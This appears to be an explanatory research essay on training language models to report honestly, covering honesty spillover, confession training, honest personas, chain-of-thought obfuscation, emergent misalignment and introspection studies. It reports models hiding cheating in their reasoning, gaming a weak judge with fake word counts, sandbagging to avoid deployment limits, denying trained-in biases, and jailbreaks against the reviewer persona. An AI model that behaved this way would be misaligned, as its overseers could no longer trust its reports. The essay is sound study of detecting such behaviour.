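Samuel Marks, who worked on the Anthropic study, argues from this that honesty training spreads only if it includes cases where the model would otherwise have lied. GPT-4.1 already admitted to wrong answers that someone else had written as if they were its own, so training it to do so taught it nothing new.

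Fine-tuning a model on honest replies it already gives barely moves its weights, so there is little change for other outputs to share. The loss on a word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that word, and the slope of the loss with respect to the word's raw score is p − 1. If the model already gives the honest reply "No, that was false" a probability of 0.99, the slope is −0.01. If it would usually have lied and gives that reply a probability of 0.1, the slope is −0.9, which is 90 times as steep.

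Li and colleagues trained a model to give some wrong answers, but not on what to say about them afterwards. Its accuracy at reporting whether an answer was true fell from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. This is a small example of falsehood spreading from answers to reports about them, though the model may have become less accurate in general rather than less honest.

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment to separate honesty from accuracy. They collected very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same answer, so it seemed to believe that answer. They trained one model to correctly call these answers false, against its apparent belief, and another to incorrectly call them true, in line with that belief. Confessions to hidden objectives mostly disappeared in the first model, but the second kept a substantial part of the effect.

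The training therefore seems to have spread a habit of reporting beliefs rather than a habit of being right. This is some of the best evidence that different kinds of report share whatever determines whether a belief reaches the output, as well as the store of beliefs. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-4.1 that only read transcripts of the original model's work was nearly as good at detecting hidden objectives, though worse at recovering the details. Because the prompt contained the objectives, the experiment doesn't show that a model would reveal a goal stored only in its weights.

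### A channel reserved for honesty

If honesty and dishonesty both spread, a developer might try to isolate one part of the output from the rest. Marks describes an "honest-only output channel", a specially marked part of the output that training rewards only for honesty. The hope is that this channel would use everything the assistant knows without picking up the assistant's reasons to lie. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a similar separation, in which the reward for a confession never affects the reward for the main answer.

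The written reasoning of current models suggests that such a channel is possible. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are going to cheat on a task or that someone is probably testing them, and then don't mention this in their answers. Marks attributes this to training, which has usually not rewarded models for hiding things in their reasoning.

Anthropic's researchers tried several ways to build the channel deliberately. They trained models to write in an unusual style inside the marked block, so that the text would seem less like the assistant's. They also trained the model to lie as the assistant in reply to the same questions it answered honestly in the block. None of these methods worked better than the simpler one of training the assistant itself to be more honest and adding the markers only when questioning it. Inside the block, the model still lied about the same information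 it had learned to lie about as the assistant, although training had rewarded only honesty there.

This is surprising because the separation looks easy in theory. In the bridge network, a single context bit turns lying on and off, and a marker around the honest block could supply that bit. But training on one set of questions doesn't require the model to learn a switch that works for every question. It could learn to be honest in the block about those questions and keep telling its other lies. A switch near the output would also come too late if the training that taught a lie had changed the stored fact or the way the model retrieves it.

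In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz and colleagues report more success. They trained an "honest persona" into a model to reveal misbehaviour that the main persona wouldn't admit. The honest persona detected reward hacks with 96% accuracy in a model that Anthropic had built for testing audits and trained to resist such detection. One commenter asked for a version that presented the same training data as an ordinary follow-up question and answer. If that worked equally well, the method would have made the assistant more honest in general, and the separate persona would be adding nothing.

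### From the answer to the reasoning

Training a model's answers can also change its reasoning. OpenAI showed that when developers penalise bad behaviour in the reasoning, a model can learn to misbehave without mentioning it there, and proposed penalising only the final output instead. Drori and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that penalising only the output can also lead a model to hide the behaviour in its reasoning.

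They identified two routes. Suppose a model reads a prompt x, writes reasoning z and then an answer y, and receives a penalty P(y) that depends only on the answer. In the standard method for training on rewards, the penalty changes the weights in proportion to

−P(y) × [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z)],

where π is the probability the model gives to each piece of text and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights.

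The second term makes the penalised answer less likely. The same weights also produce the reasoning, so learning to make answers look safe may make the reasoning look safe too. Using separate models for the reasoning and the answer, which Drori and colleagues call "mind and face", blocks this route through shared weights.

The first term makes the reasoning that came before a penalised answer less likely. This is the route through shared context, and it doesn't need shared weights, so it works even if a separate model wrote the reasoning. Suppose an answer gets a penalty of 1 for mentioning a hint, and it mentions the hint 80% of the time if the reasoning did and 20% of the time if it didn't. The average penalty is then 0.8 when the reasoning mentions the hint and 0.2 when it doesn't. Training will favour reasoning that leaves the hint out, even though the penalty is based only on the answer.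 Dropping the first term prevents this, because the penalty then updates only the answer, while the reasoning still receives the reward for doing the task. Drori and colleagues call this "reward targeting".

They tested both remedies on three tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B had to solve a puzzle by running a script that checked its answer, and it could succeed reliably only by reading the answer out of the script. In the second, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were random, so it needed the hint in the prompt. In the third, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial and was penalized for writing out the expanded derivative in the answer.

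| Task | After penalising the answer | With two models and reward targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with a script | The model still submits the right answer, but its reasoning mentions reading the script less often | Spillover disappears and reward stays high |
| Question with a hint | The model still uses the hint, but its reasoning mentions it much less often | Mentions stay about as common as with no penalty, but reward falls close to zero |
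| Factoring a derivative | The expanded derivative vanishes from the reasoning | Most of it returns, at the same reward |

Using separate models wasn't enough on its own. In the polynomial task, the expanded derivative stayed rare in the reasoning when using two models was the only change, so most of that effect probably came through the context. In the hint task, using two models kept the hint visible in the reasoning but reduced reward somewhat. In the puzzle, the full recovery came from combining both remedies.

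The polynomial task is also the weakest example of hiding. A reader pointed out that the penalised behaviour there is writing the expanded derivative, so a model that doesn't write it isn't hiding anything. The researchers agreed, and now describe the task as a case where training on answers greatly changed the reasoning, but not as obfuscation. In the other two tasks, the model kept using the script or the hint but left this out of its reasoning.

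Leaving something out is not in itself lying, but some of the reasoning also described using one method when the model had clearly used another. If the model represented what it was really doing, that would be a false report that no one had directly rewarded. The experiments don't establish whether the model had such a representation.

### False answers that hardly spread

Africa and Pfau, whose study of blog posts gave an earlier example of a model contradicting its own activations, then trained models on such false answers. Qwen 2.5 32B had guessed the author's gender for 400 posts and got 29% of them wrong. They trained one copy on the reasoning that led to right guesses and another on the reasoning that led to wrong ones. In a second version, they used only reasoning that had led to right guesses, but for one copy they changed the last word to the opposite gender.

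Africa and Pfau measured deception on an unrelated test, the 90 questions about censored Chinese topics from Casademunt and colleagues. Copies trained on false answers adopted the government's framing and deflected questions as often as copies trained on true answers. If training on falsehoods made a model generally dishonest, the copies trained on false answers should have done both more often. All four copies adopted the government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model, which anyone who had trained only on true answers could have mistaken for honesty spreading. The result held in Gemma 3 27B and with two other training methods, one based on rewards and one on preferred answers.

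One reason might be that the model didn't know its guesses were wrong. Africa and Pfau therefore also trained it on the 34 persuasive wrong answers from the earlier example, where a probe could often recover the truth. This was the only training that increased the official framing, but the effect was small, and it didn't make the model lie more under pressure on the MASK benchmark. Thirty-four examples is very few, so a larger set might have had a larger effect.

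Africa and Pfau suspect that giving false answers isn't enough to make a model generally deceptive. The model may also need to act over a long period, hold private information and repeatedly succeed in concealing it. None of their experiments included these conditions, so this remains a guess.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of the opposite result. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 answers to ordinary coding requests. The code in these answers had security flaws that the answers didn't mention. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports this behavior in roughly 20% of GPT-4o's responses and about 50% of those from the later GPT-4.1. Fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice has similar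 effects.

Most of these tests count answers that a judge finds harmful, which may not be lies. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured honesty directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice, and compared it with copies trained on good answers in the same subjects. On the part of the MASK benchmark where a user asks for facts, the honesty score was 34.3 after wrong mathematics and 56.9 after correct mathematics. For medicine, the scores were 38.0 after bad advice and 55.1 after good advice. On the part that asks for disinformation, insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but wrong mathematics raised it.

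A second benchmark, which measures how often a model's answer contradicts its reasoning, gave less consistent results. Llama's deception rate rose from 26.9% to 34.5% after fine-tuning on severely bad medical advice, but was almost unchanged, at 26.8%, after fine-tuning on severely insecure code. Insecure code appears to increase deception only when compared with the copy trained on good code, whose rate fell to 24.7%.

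A small share of bad training data can make a model less honest. When Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical answers into an ordinary set of instructions, a 1% share lowered Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score by 25% relative to the original model, but lowered Llama's by only 8%. They also simulated a chatbot that trains on its own conversations, and found that it became less honest when 10% of its users were biased. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty from 1% to 5% of bad data, and only slight improvement when developers reduced the share from higher levels.

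Broad misalignment seems to need a much larger share of bad training data. Drake and Eberstadt recount that in the experiments behind OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o became broadly misaligned only when about 25% of answers were incorrect in health data, and about 75% in code. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but honesty under pressure may be easier to damage than good behaviour in general. The OpenAI work also found that training a model to exploit flaws in real coding tasks made it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight without making it broadly misaligned, so dishonesty can spread by itself.

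Further training can quickly undo the damage. In the same OpenAI experiments, training on 200 harmless examples removed all the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, around 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected the model. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. Some apparent changes in a model's character may therefore be responses to surface features of the text.

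### How small a change is enough

Rao and colleagues produced the initial misalignment with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible. At that rank, the adapter's two thin matrices are just two lists of numbers, a and b, and the output of a weight matrix W changes from Wx to

Wx + b(a·x).

The adapter can only push the activations in one fixed direction, b, by an amount that depends on how well the input matches a. If b makes advice more harmful in general, the effect stays within finance only when a matches financial questions and nothing else.

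That suggests why narrow training can affect other behavior. A small adapter has too few parameters to learn a separate skill, so training amplifies something already in the model. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of increasing rank.

| Adapter rank | Broadly misaligned answers | Insecure-code rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 3.2% |
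| 32 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Misalignment spread less with larger adapters, which also, with some noise, produced more of the insecure code they had been trained on. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the original weights, left only about 0.3% of answers misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training builds a dedicated solution for the code when there is enough capacity, and otherwise reuses an existing "persona" associated with bad behaviour. Similarly, Csordás and colleagues' small networks shared weights between tasks only when they had no unused weights left.

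The table comes from one training run per rank, and the pattern doesn't always hold. In one of five repeats at rank 32, the adapter caused no more misalignment than training on secure code did. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed little misalignment from insecure code at any rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still misaligned about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers, so extra capacity doesn't always keep training narrow. Drake and Eberstadt think this is because openly harmful advice is closer to the persona than flawed code is.

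The persona also can't be the whole mechanism. Adding its direction to the activations of a related model made 2.8% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing the direction from a model that had learned from openly harmful data cut misalignment from 21% to 10%. But when researchers steered the model away from the direction during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%. With that direction blocked, training seems to have produced misalignment in another way.

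Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for ways to train a model that would leave it misaligned in only one subject. They cite an earlier finding that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than misalignment in one subject, and more stable. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, hoping that some run would fit the advice equally well but behave better on other subjects. No run did so by a meaningful margin. In most cases, the better a model fitted its training data, the more misaligned it became.

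The pattern was the reverse with insecure code, where models with larger adapters fitted the data better and misbehaved less. All of Zhang and colleagues' runs used LoRA, which may be part of the reason, but the results with bad medical advice suggest the data matters at least as much. Whether a narrow solution is harder to learn seems to depend on how much the narrow behaviour has in common with something broader the model can already do.

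### What separates the cases

The sharpest contrast is between two cases of fine-tuning models of similar size on wrong answers in one narrow subject. The effect of training on Africa and Pfau's false guesses hardly spread to other outputs, while the effect of training on bad medical advice spread widely.

Africa and Pfau favour the explanation that models treat the two kinds of example differently. A wrong guess about a blogger's gender looks like an honest mistake, and a model can learn it as an arbitrary rule. Only a careless or malicious adviser would give advice that would injure a patient, so a model can easily fit such examples by becoming more like that adviser. The results on admissions support this explanation, since honesty spread much better when the training matched what the model seemed to believe.

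Experiments with prompt wording also support this. Drake and Eberstadt used inoculation, in which the training prompts ask for the bad behaviour, so that the examples show a model following instructions rather than choosing to do harm. With the same insecure code as training data, this reduced misalignment from 4.75% to zero. Africa and Pfau told the model in the prompt that it was playing a deceiver who knew the truth. They expected this might make the dishonesty spread, but found no consistent effect. A model that lies because it was told to is also following instructions, so their prompt may have worked as an inoculation, which would explain the lack of a consistent effect.

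The size of the change to the weights may matter too. Africa and Pfau mostly trained the model on text it had written itself, and by Marks's reasoning, training a model on what it already tends to say changes its weights little. An assistant would rarely write dangerous medical advice unprompted, so learning to write it takes a larger change. The size of the change can't explain everything, because the copy with reversed answers had to learn conclusions that contradicted its own reasoning, and it was no more dishonest than the others. However, only the final word in those examples was unlikely, and the model might have written the rest anyway.

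None of these studies varied one factor while holding the others fixed. A cleaner experiment would use two sets of false answers to which the model assigns equally low probability before training. The model would represent one set as false and mistakenly represent the other as true. Training adapters of several ranks on each set, with matching true answers as a control, would show whether dishonesty spreads because the trained answers contradict what the model represents as true or because training changed the model a great deal.

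Marks's condition is the most practical finding here for a developer who wants honesty to spread, but it is hard to meet. Training has to include questions on which the model would have lied, and the developer has to know the truth well enough to reward it. Sycophancy about checkable facts meets both requirements, but the hidden theft of the diamond doesn't, because a developer who can't tell that the model is lying can't correct the lie. The developer then has to hope that honesty learned on easier questions carries over to the theft.

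## Do shared weights help a model report on itself?

A model can admit to a lie only if it has access to what it did and is willing to report it. Suppose a driver seems to hope that a closed bridge is open, and an assistant says it is open for that reason. When asked why, the assistant says it relied on the traffic data. If the process that writes this explanation receives no information about the effect of the driver's hopes, the model lacks access, and rewarding honesty won't help until that information reaches the process. If the information is available but the model leaves it out, the model is unwilling to report it.

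Shared weights could plausibly help a model access what it needs to report on itself, because the reporter can reuse the computation that produced the answer. They do much less to make the model willing to report honestly. Anthropic's honest-only channel ran on the same weights as the assistant and still repeated the assistant's lies.

Researchers test for privileged access by training two models on the same data about one of them. If that model describes itself better than the other model describes it, it probably has information that the training data didn't supply.

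### Three kinds of self-explanation

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran this comparison on three kinds of explanation. (This is not the group that wrote *Spilling the Beans*.) For each kind, they used an existing interpretability method to find the right answers, then fine-tuned models to give those answers in words.

- **Feature descriptions** say which inputs activate a particular direction in the model's activations. If "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" all activate it, a good description is "city names". The explainer receives the direction itself, inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go.
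- **Patching predictions** say how patching would change the output. For example, a model completing "Paris is the capital of" might switch from France to Italy after receiving activations from a sentence about Rome.
- **Hint predictions** say whether the model's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a line such as "Hint: B", and what the new answer would be.

| Explanation | Model explained | Score when it explains itself | Score when another model explains it |
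|---|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Patching predictions | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 54.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Hint predictions | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 58.1 (Llama-3.1-8B) |

The first row gives a judge's rating out of 100, and the others give the percentage of predictions that were exactly right. The larger Llama-3.1-70B didn't do better, scoring at most 74.1 at describing the smaller Llama's features. Self-explanation also needed less training data. When trained on 0.8% of the features, Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores on four measures, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66% of its own.

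The models needed this training. Before it, Qwen got 5% of the patching predictions and 9% of the hint predictions exactly right. It predicted for only 8.6% of the questions that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen questions where this happened about half the time. So sharing weights with the process that chose the answer was not enough for an accurate report.

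### Access or a common format

Two other Llama models described Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as it did. Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.1, neither significantly different from Llama-3.1-8B's own 76.2. Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer's success depends on how closely its activations resemble those of the model it explains. Results from the 70-billion-parameter model support this. Its activations have a different size, so it needed an extra layer to convert the smaller model's directions into its own format. It scored 63.9 when that layer started out random and 74.1 when the researchers had already fitted the layer to match the two models' activations.

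Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that this kind of advantage "follows from the architecture", because a model already works in its own representational format, while any other model has to learn to translate. On their view, the advantage doesn't show that the model has a special way of examining itself.

This account is convincing for the feature descriptions but fits the hint predictions less well. In that task, the explainer receives no activations. Both models read the same text, yet the gap between them is 25 points, the largest of the three. A model may do well on this task by working out what it would answer with and without the hint, then comparing the two. Singh and colleagues discuss this possibility, called self-simulation, in connection with an earlier study. They accept that it counts as privileged access, but not as introspection in the strong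 sense, which requires the model to represent its own internal states as such.

They illustrate the difference with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate without anything in the system representing its own processing. A rule like this might be good enough for catching lies, because a developer needs the report to depend on whether the model lied. Whether the model represents the lie as a state of its own matters much less.

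But another of their experiments shows that a model's report can depend on the wrong thing. In 2025, Jack Lindsey had added the direction for a concept to Claude's activations and found that Claude could sometimes detect the change. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open-weight models and added a condition in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected many of the real interventions and rarely reported one on ordinary trials, but they also often reported one when only the prompt had changed. Even with "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish the two cases. They seem to have detected that something was unusual without having access to what it was.

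### When another model predicts just as well

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested privileged access on a much wider range of behaviour. They had an AI agent look for odd responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that picks a random number. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed the variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

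The researchers turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about themselves and about each other, with 23,944 examples in each set. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new questions per model, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the transcript, did about equally well.

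Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, who used almost the same pair of models. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or may appear only after a model has learned the general patterns in its behaviour, which would take more data when the questions are so varied.

The tasks also differ in how easily a model could simulate itself. In the hint task, the behaviour is a single answer letter, which the model can compute while reading the question. In the other study, the behaviour is how often something happens across many long responses, and the model has to predict this in a single word without first writing any of them. If the advantage comes from self-simulation, it should disappear in the other study.

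That can't be the whole explanation, because results are mixed even for short answers. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also compared how well Llama and Qwen models explain themselves and each other, and found no consistent advantage for self-explanation. The explainer's general ability mattered at least as much as whether it was explaining its own behaviour.

### Explanations that follow behaviour

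Another kind of evidence comes from cases where a model's behaviour changes but the explanations it trains on don't. Suppose a model answers A when a question includes a hint and B when it doesn't, and researchers train it to say that removing the hint would change its answer. During this training, its behaviour drifts until it answers B either way. If the model is only repeating what it learned, it will still say that its answer would change, but if its explanation draws on the computation behind the answer, it should say that its answer would stay the same.

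Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that the second outcome was more common. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to minimise

−log p(e | q) + λ × KL,

where e is the correct explanation for the original model, q is the question about its behaviour, and KL measures how far the model's answers have drifted from the original ones. With λ = 1, some drift remained. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints and 82% of the time on moral judgements of a user's conduct. The figure was 63% for explanations of when it refused requests.

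They also patched activations at many places in the model and found that the effects on the answer and on the explanation correlated at 0.89. Some correlation is inevitable, because the question about the model's behaviour includes the original question, and changing how the model reads that tends to affect everything that follows. By comparison, a model trained with λ = 0 had a correlation of only 0.53, and its explanations fitted the original model better than they fitted the λ = 0 model.

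This is good evidence that a model can learn to base its reports on the computation that produces its answers. The comparison shows that shared weights don't guarantee this, since both models used one set of weights for answers and explanations. Guo and colleagues think the main requirement is that the training explanations stay mostly true of the model as it changes. Training a model on explanations that no longer fit its behaviour might therefore teach it to recite them.

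*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by Belinda Li from the original study, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. That seems right, but none of these experiments gave the model a reason to hide anything, so they measure its access to facts about itself and don't test its willingness to report them.

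### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI's confessions are an attempt to train willingness. The procedure has four steps.

1. The model answers a user's request, and a judge rewards the answer in the usual way.
2. A system message asks the same model for a confession. The model lists what a good answer should have achieved, says whether its own answer did so and with what evidence, and notes any uncertainties or conflicts.
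3. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The model keeps whatever reward it earned for the answer, even if it confesses to having cheated.
4. Both rewards update the same weights.

Barak and colleagues compare this to a tip line that rewards wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds of their wrongdoing. The judge doesn't need to know the right answer to the task, so developers can add confessions to all of a model's ordinary training instead of building special tests.

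They expect honesty to be the "path of least resistance". As described earlier, an honest confession earns more reward than a false one if it is more likely to convince the judge. It should be more convincing because checking a single fault that the model has pointed out is much easier than finding every fault in a long answer. The more blatant the cheating, the better the evidence the model can offer. Consistent with this, failed confessions came more often from confusion than from intentional misbehaviour.

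The argument is weaker when a judge can't check an admission. A judge can confirm that a program skips its tests, but it can't easily confirm that a model gave bad advice because of a goal it acquired in training. A test of sandbagging hints at this difficulty. The prompt said that the developers wouldn't deploy a model that scored above 50%. After confession training, the model often admitted submitting wrong answers but left out its motive, which was to stay under the limit. The researchers regard these as borderline cases.

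One experiment used the same weak judge for answers and confessions, to see what happens when a model can fool its judge. The tasks set a word count for each sentence. One asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whatever their real length. The judge became worse at noticing violations as training went on. Yet when the model had broken the rule, the accuracy of its confessions rose to nearly 100%. In the chef's letter task, for example, it admitted that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words.

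The model's confessions also remained accurate when it had followed the instructions, so it hadn't just learned to confess every time. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a judge too weak to grade an answer can still reward an honest report about it. But it didn't include a comparison model trained on the same task without confessions, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding honesty.

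### Did the model become more honest?

Samuel Marks doubts that confession training made OpenAI's model more honest. Marks thinks honesty training generalizes only when it corrects lies the model would otherwise have told, and there may have been none here. The ordinary training tasks gave the model no particular reason to lie in its confession, and GPT-5-Thinking, the model in the original experiments, already confessed fairly well without special training. OpenAI's researchers examined the trained model's failed confessions and found confusion and ambiguity but no deliberate omissions. At Marks's request, they ran the same check on the model before confession training and again found no deliberate omissions.

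Marks first suspected that the model had learned to suit the particular judge that graded its confessions. Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, replied that the tests used a different judge, which was instructed to check only whether the confession mentioned a specific misdeed. Marks accepted this and now thinks the model probably became more thorough. Wu agreed that this might be true but wouldn't rule out that the model had become more honest, and argued that for most purposes trying harder to get the right answer is close to being more honest. Wu acknowledged that on some tests the model became slightly more likely to confess to things it hadn't done. Boaz Barak agreed that the tests were designed to produce bad behaviour rather than false confessions, and said the better test would be to train with confessions on a much larger scale.

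They also disagree about the word-count experiment. Wu thinks the model would have been dishonest without confession training, and Barak expects that without it, confession accuracy would have stayed flat. Marks suspects it would have risen anyway. In unpublished experiments on a similar task, models that learned to cheat didn't seem to get worse at recognising cheating, and Marks hasn't seen learning to cheat make a model more likely to hide it when asked. A comparison model trained without confessions would settle this, but the experiment didn't include one.

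Marks's argument about what the experiments show so far is stronger. If a model never deliberately leaves out a misdeed before training, a better score afterwards can't show that it became more willing to admit one. Wu's point about thoroughness still matters in practice, because a developer who wants to know what went wrong benefits from a complete report regardless of why it is complete.

The experiments also don't show how much the shared weights contributed. Confessions worked even when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer, so they don't depend on rereading an admission in its reasoning. But the model could still have found the fault by rereading its answer, as any capable reviewer might. Barak and colleagues propose testing whether a model's confessions are more accurate for its own transcripts than for another model's.

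### The honest persona

Split Personality Training runs nearly that test on a model that does refuse to confess. Dietz and colleagues keep a LoRA adapter switched off while the model answers, then switch it on and insert a marker followed by an instruction, such as telling the model it is now free to review its answer honestly. The adapted model, called the honest persona, writes a review that ends with PASS or FAIL. The researchers delete the review before the conversation continues, so neither the user nor the main model sees it.

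The training examples need to teach the persona to use what the model knows. If an outsider could write the same reviews from the answer alone, the easiest thing to learn would be to predict the outsider's reviews, much as Christiano's imitator predicts a labeller. Dietz and colleagues therefore gave the model each task twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with one that encouraged some fault, such as flattery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reviews knowing which prompt had produced each answer.

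They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that follows a set of invented biases. It has learned that reward models favour these biases, one of which is to add population figures in brackets whenever it mentions a country. It was also trained to deny doing this, so it never admitted to it under ordinary questioning.

| Reviewer | Biased answers detected | Clean answers passed | Average |
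|---|---|---|---|
| The biased model, without the persona | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B, without training | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Honest persona that reads the original activations | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The persona in the third row reads a slightly changed version of the activations that produced the answer, because its adapter is active while the model rereads the whole conversation. The last row comes from a version that switches the adapter on only after the marker, so the persona reads the original activations. If direct access to those activations were the main reason for the method's success, this version should have done at least as well, but it averaged only 87.3%, even with training examples from the biased model itself. The result isn't conclusive, because this version also prevents the adapter from learning to highlight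 useful information in the earlier text.

Some of the persona's reviews contained knowledge that an outsider couldn't have. They mentioned that the model's reward model favoured population figures, and often named the fictional Oxford study from which the biased model had learned this. When the researchers activated the persona in an empty conversation and asked it about itself, it often listed the biases it had learned. That conversation contained no answer for it to reread, so this knowledge must have come from the weights.

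The persona was bad at spotting invented statistics unless its training included examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a figure without representing it as false. If so, even an honest reporter would have no hidden knowledge to reveal.

### An outsider with the same training

The 46.1% in the table may overstate the value of the persona's access, because the ordinary Llama had no training as a reviewer. *Ablating Split Personality Training*, later work by a member of the team, removes parts of the method one at a time and includes a fairer comparison.

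Training an adapter on the ordinary Llama worked as well as training it on the biased model. The ordinary model had never learned the biases, so it had none of its own to report. It described the same answers in different terms, such as "padding" a definition with irrelevant figures. The biased model mentioned "reward" in 10.8% of its reviews, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary model. The biased model therefore had some extra knowledge about itself, but detecting the behaviour didn't require it.

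The separate persona was also unnecessary. An adapter trained to respond to an ordinary follow-up question from the user reached 95.2% accuracy on new examples after one and a half passes through the training data, while the version with the persona needed four passes to reach 92.9%. Both kinds of training gave over 92% accuracy on the biased model's answers, whichever of six questions the reviewer received. Training only on PASS or FAIL, without the written review, made no consistent difference.

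Given these results, the 96% is little evidence that the training gave the reporter access to hidden knowledge. The training did clearly overcome the biased model's refusal to report, since that model had previously reported none of its biases. However, the ordinary Llama shares the biased model's original weights and lacks only the changes that taught the biases, so the comparison doesn't show how well an unrelated model would do. The bias is also fairly obvious to anyone who has learned to look for padding. Access might matter more for a lie that leaves no trace in the answer, such as a false claim about which of two routes the model had calculated to be faster.

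### What the designs share and separate

Both designs reuse what the answering model has learned, as the reporter in the 2021 paper on latent knowledge was meant to. They differ in how they separate the report from the answer.

| | Confession | Honest persona |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The same for answer and report | The same, plus an adapter for the report |
| Activations behind the answer | Available unchanged | Slightly altered, except in the weaker version |
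| Training | Separate rewards, same weights | Changes only the adapter |
| Can training the report change the answers? | Yes | No |

Separate rewards remove a direct reason to lie in a confession, but they don't prevent spillover between confessions and answers. An adapter that is off during the answer prevents spillover from the report to the answer, but not the reverse, because later training of the main model would change the weights the persona runs on.

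The persona also seems partly independent of what happens to the main model in a conversation. In 30 attempts to trick the main model into producing harmful text, the persona never approved the result. But attacks aimed at the persona itself succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding the words "I note I am being jailbroken" to the instruction protected a Qwen model through 50 further attempts, but didn't help a Gemma model.

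The persona can't affect the main model's answers, which protects them but also means that its honesty can't improve them. A driver who asks about the closed bridge would still hear that it is open. Barak and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for confessions, which report misbehaviour after it has happened.
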